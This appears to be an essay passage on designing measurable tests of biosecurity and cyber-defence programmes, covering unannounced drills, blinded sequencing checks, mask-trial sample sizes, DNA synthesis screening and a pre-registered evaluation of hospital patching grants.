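A useful exercise produces a number that can get worse. For stockpiled respirators, that number might be how many hours it takes to give 90 per cent of a power station's staff one that fits. The organisers should give no warning of the date and let an outside team choose the scenario, because staff who know what is coming will do better than they would in an emergency.

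Natural outbreaks can show how quickly a country detects disease. Public health experts have proposed a "7-1-7" target of detecting an outbreak within seven days of its start, reporting it within one more day, and beginning an effective response within another seven. To test a sequencing programme, a sponsor could add harmless genetic material to some samples without telling the laboratory, then measure the smallest amount the laboratory detects and how long detection takes. Such tests are especially important for slow diseases that spread unnoticed.

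The number of days to a vaccine is easy to compare with the 326 it took for Covid. However, a drill can time design and a first production batch but not a large trial, which needs an outbreak. Uganda's two Sudan virus outbreaks allowed a comparison between real responses, but most of the time saved in the second came from having doses and a trial plan ready, so a funder shouldn't expect the same gain against a new virus.

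Ordinary colds and influenza can stand in for an engineered pathogen when testing masks or clean air, but the trial has to be large enough. If 20 per cent of people in a building normally get infected over a winter, a trial with 200 people in each group would probably detect a fall to 10 per cent. Detecting a fall to 16 per cent would take more than 1,400 in each group, and more still if people infect each other. A small trial that finds no effect may therefore have missed a real benefit, even one that would matter a lot when combined with other measures.

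DNA screening is the easiest to test. Researchers could repeat the earlier test with 1918 influenza sequences and see how many companies still fill the order. A fall from 36 companies to 5 would be less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker needs only one.

### Setting up the check before spending

*Measuring Policy Effectiveness of Cyber Defensibility and Deterrence* (Healey, 2024) recommends four steps: choose indicators, measure their current trends, predict how a successful policy would change them, and then track them. Policymakers often skip the prediction. The US military's policy of "defending forward", which means disrupting hackers on foreign networks before they strike, was supposed to make attacking the country much harder. Its supporters never said whether attacks should fall steeply or just grow more slowly, so it is hard to tell whether the policy has worked.

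Suppose a foundation wants to pay for 40 hospitals to install patches faster. It can pick 20 at random to get the money now and give it to the other 20 a year later. Before paying anything, it writes down the following.

| Part of the check | What the foundation writes down |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Hospitals take 60 days to install urgent patches, and testers with ten days each break into 16 of the 20 |
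| Prediction | After a year, the funded hospitals take 10 days, and the testers break into 8 |
| Rival explanation | Suppliers made patches easier to install, so the unfunded hospitals improved just as much |
| Failure | The funded hospitals take over 30 days, or are less than 20 days faster than the others, or testers still break into 14 or more |

The testers may use any method, including stolen passwords. If patching gets faster but the testers still break in as often as before, real attackers could probably switch methods too.

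The foundation shouldn't judge the programme by how many hospitals suffer a real attack. Suppose each hospital normally has a 10 per cent chance of a serious attack in a year and the programme halves it. With 20 funded hospitals and 20 unfunded ones, there is still a 39 per cent chance that the funded group suffers at least as many attacks as the unfunded group. The foundation could easily cancel a programme that worked or praise one that did nothing.

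It should also decide in advance how to respond to each kind of failure. If patches still take too long to install, the money may have gone to the wrong bottleneck. If patches are installed quickly but the testers still break in, the next grant should go to fixing whatever weakness they used.
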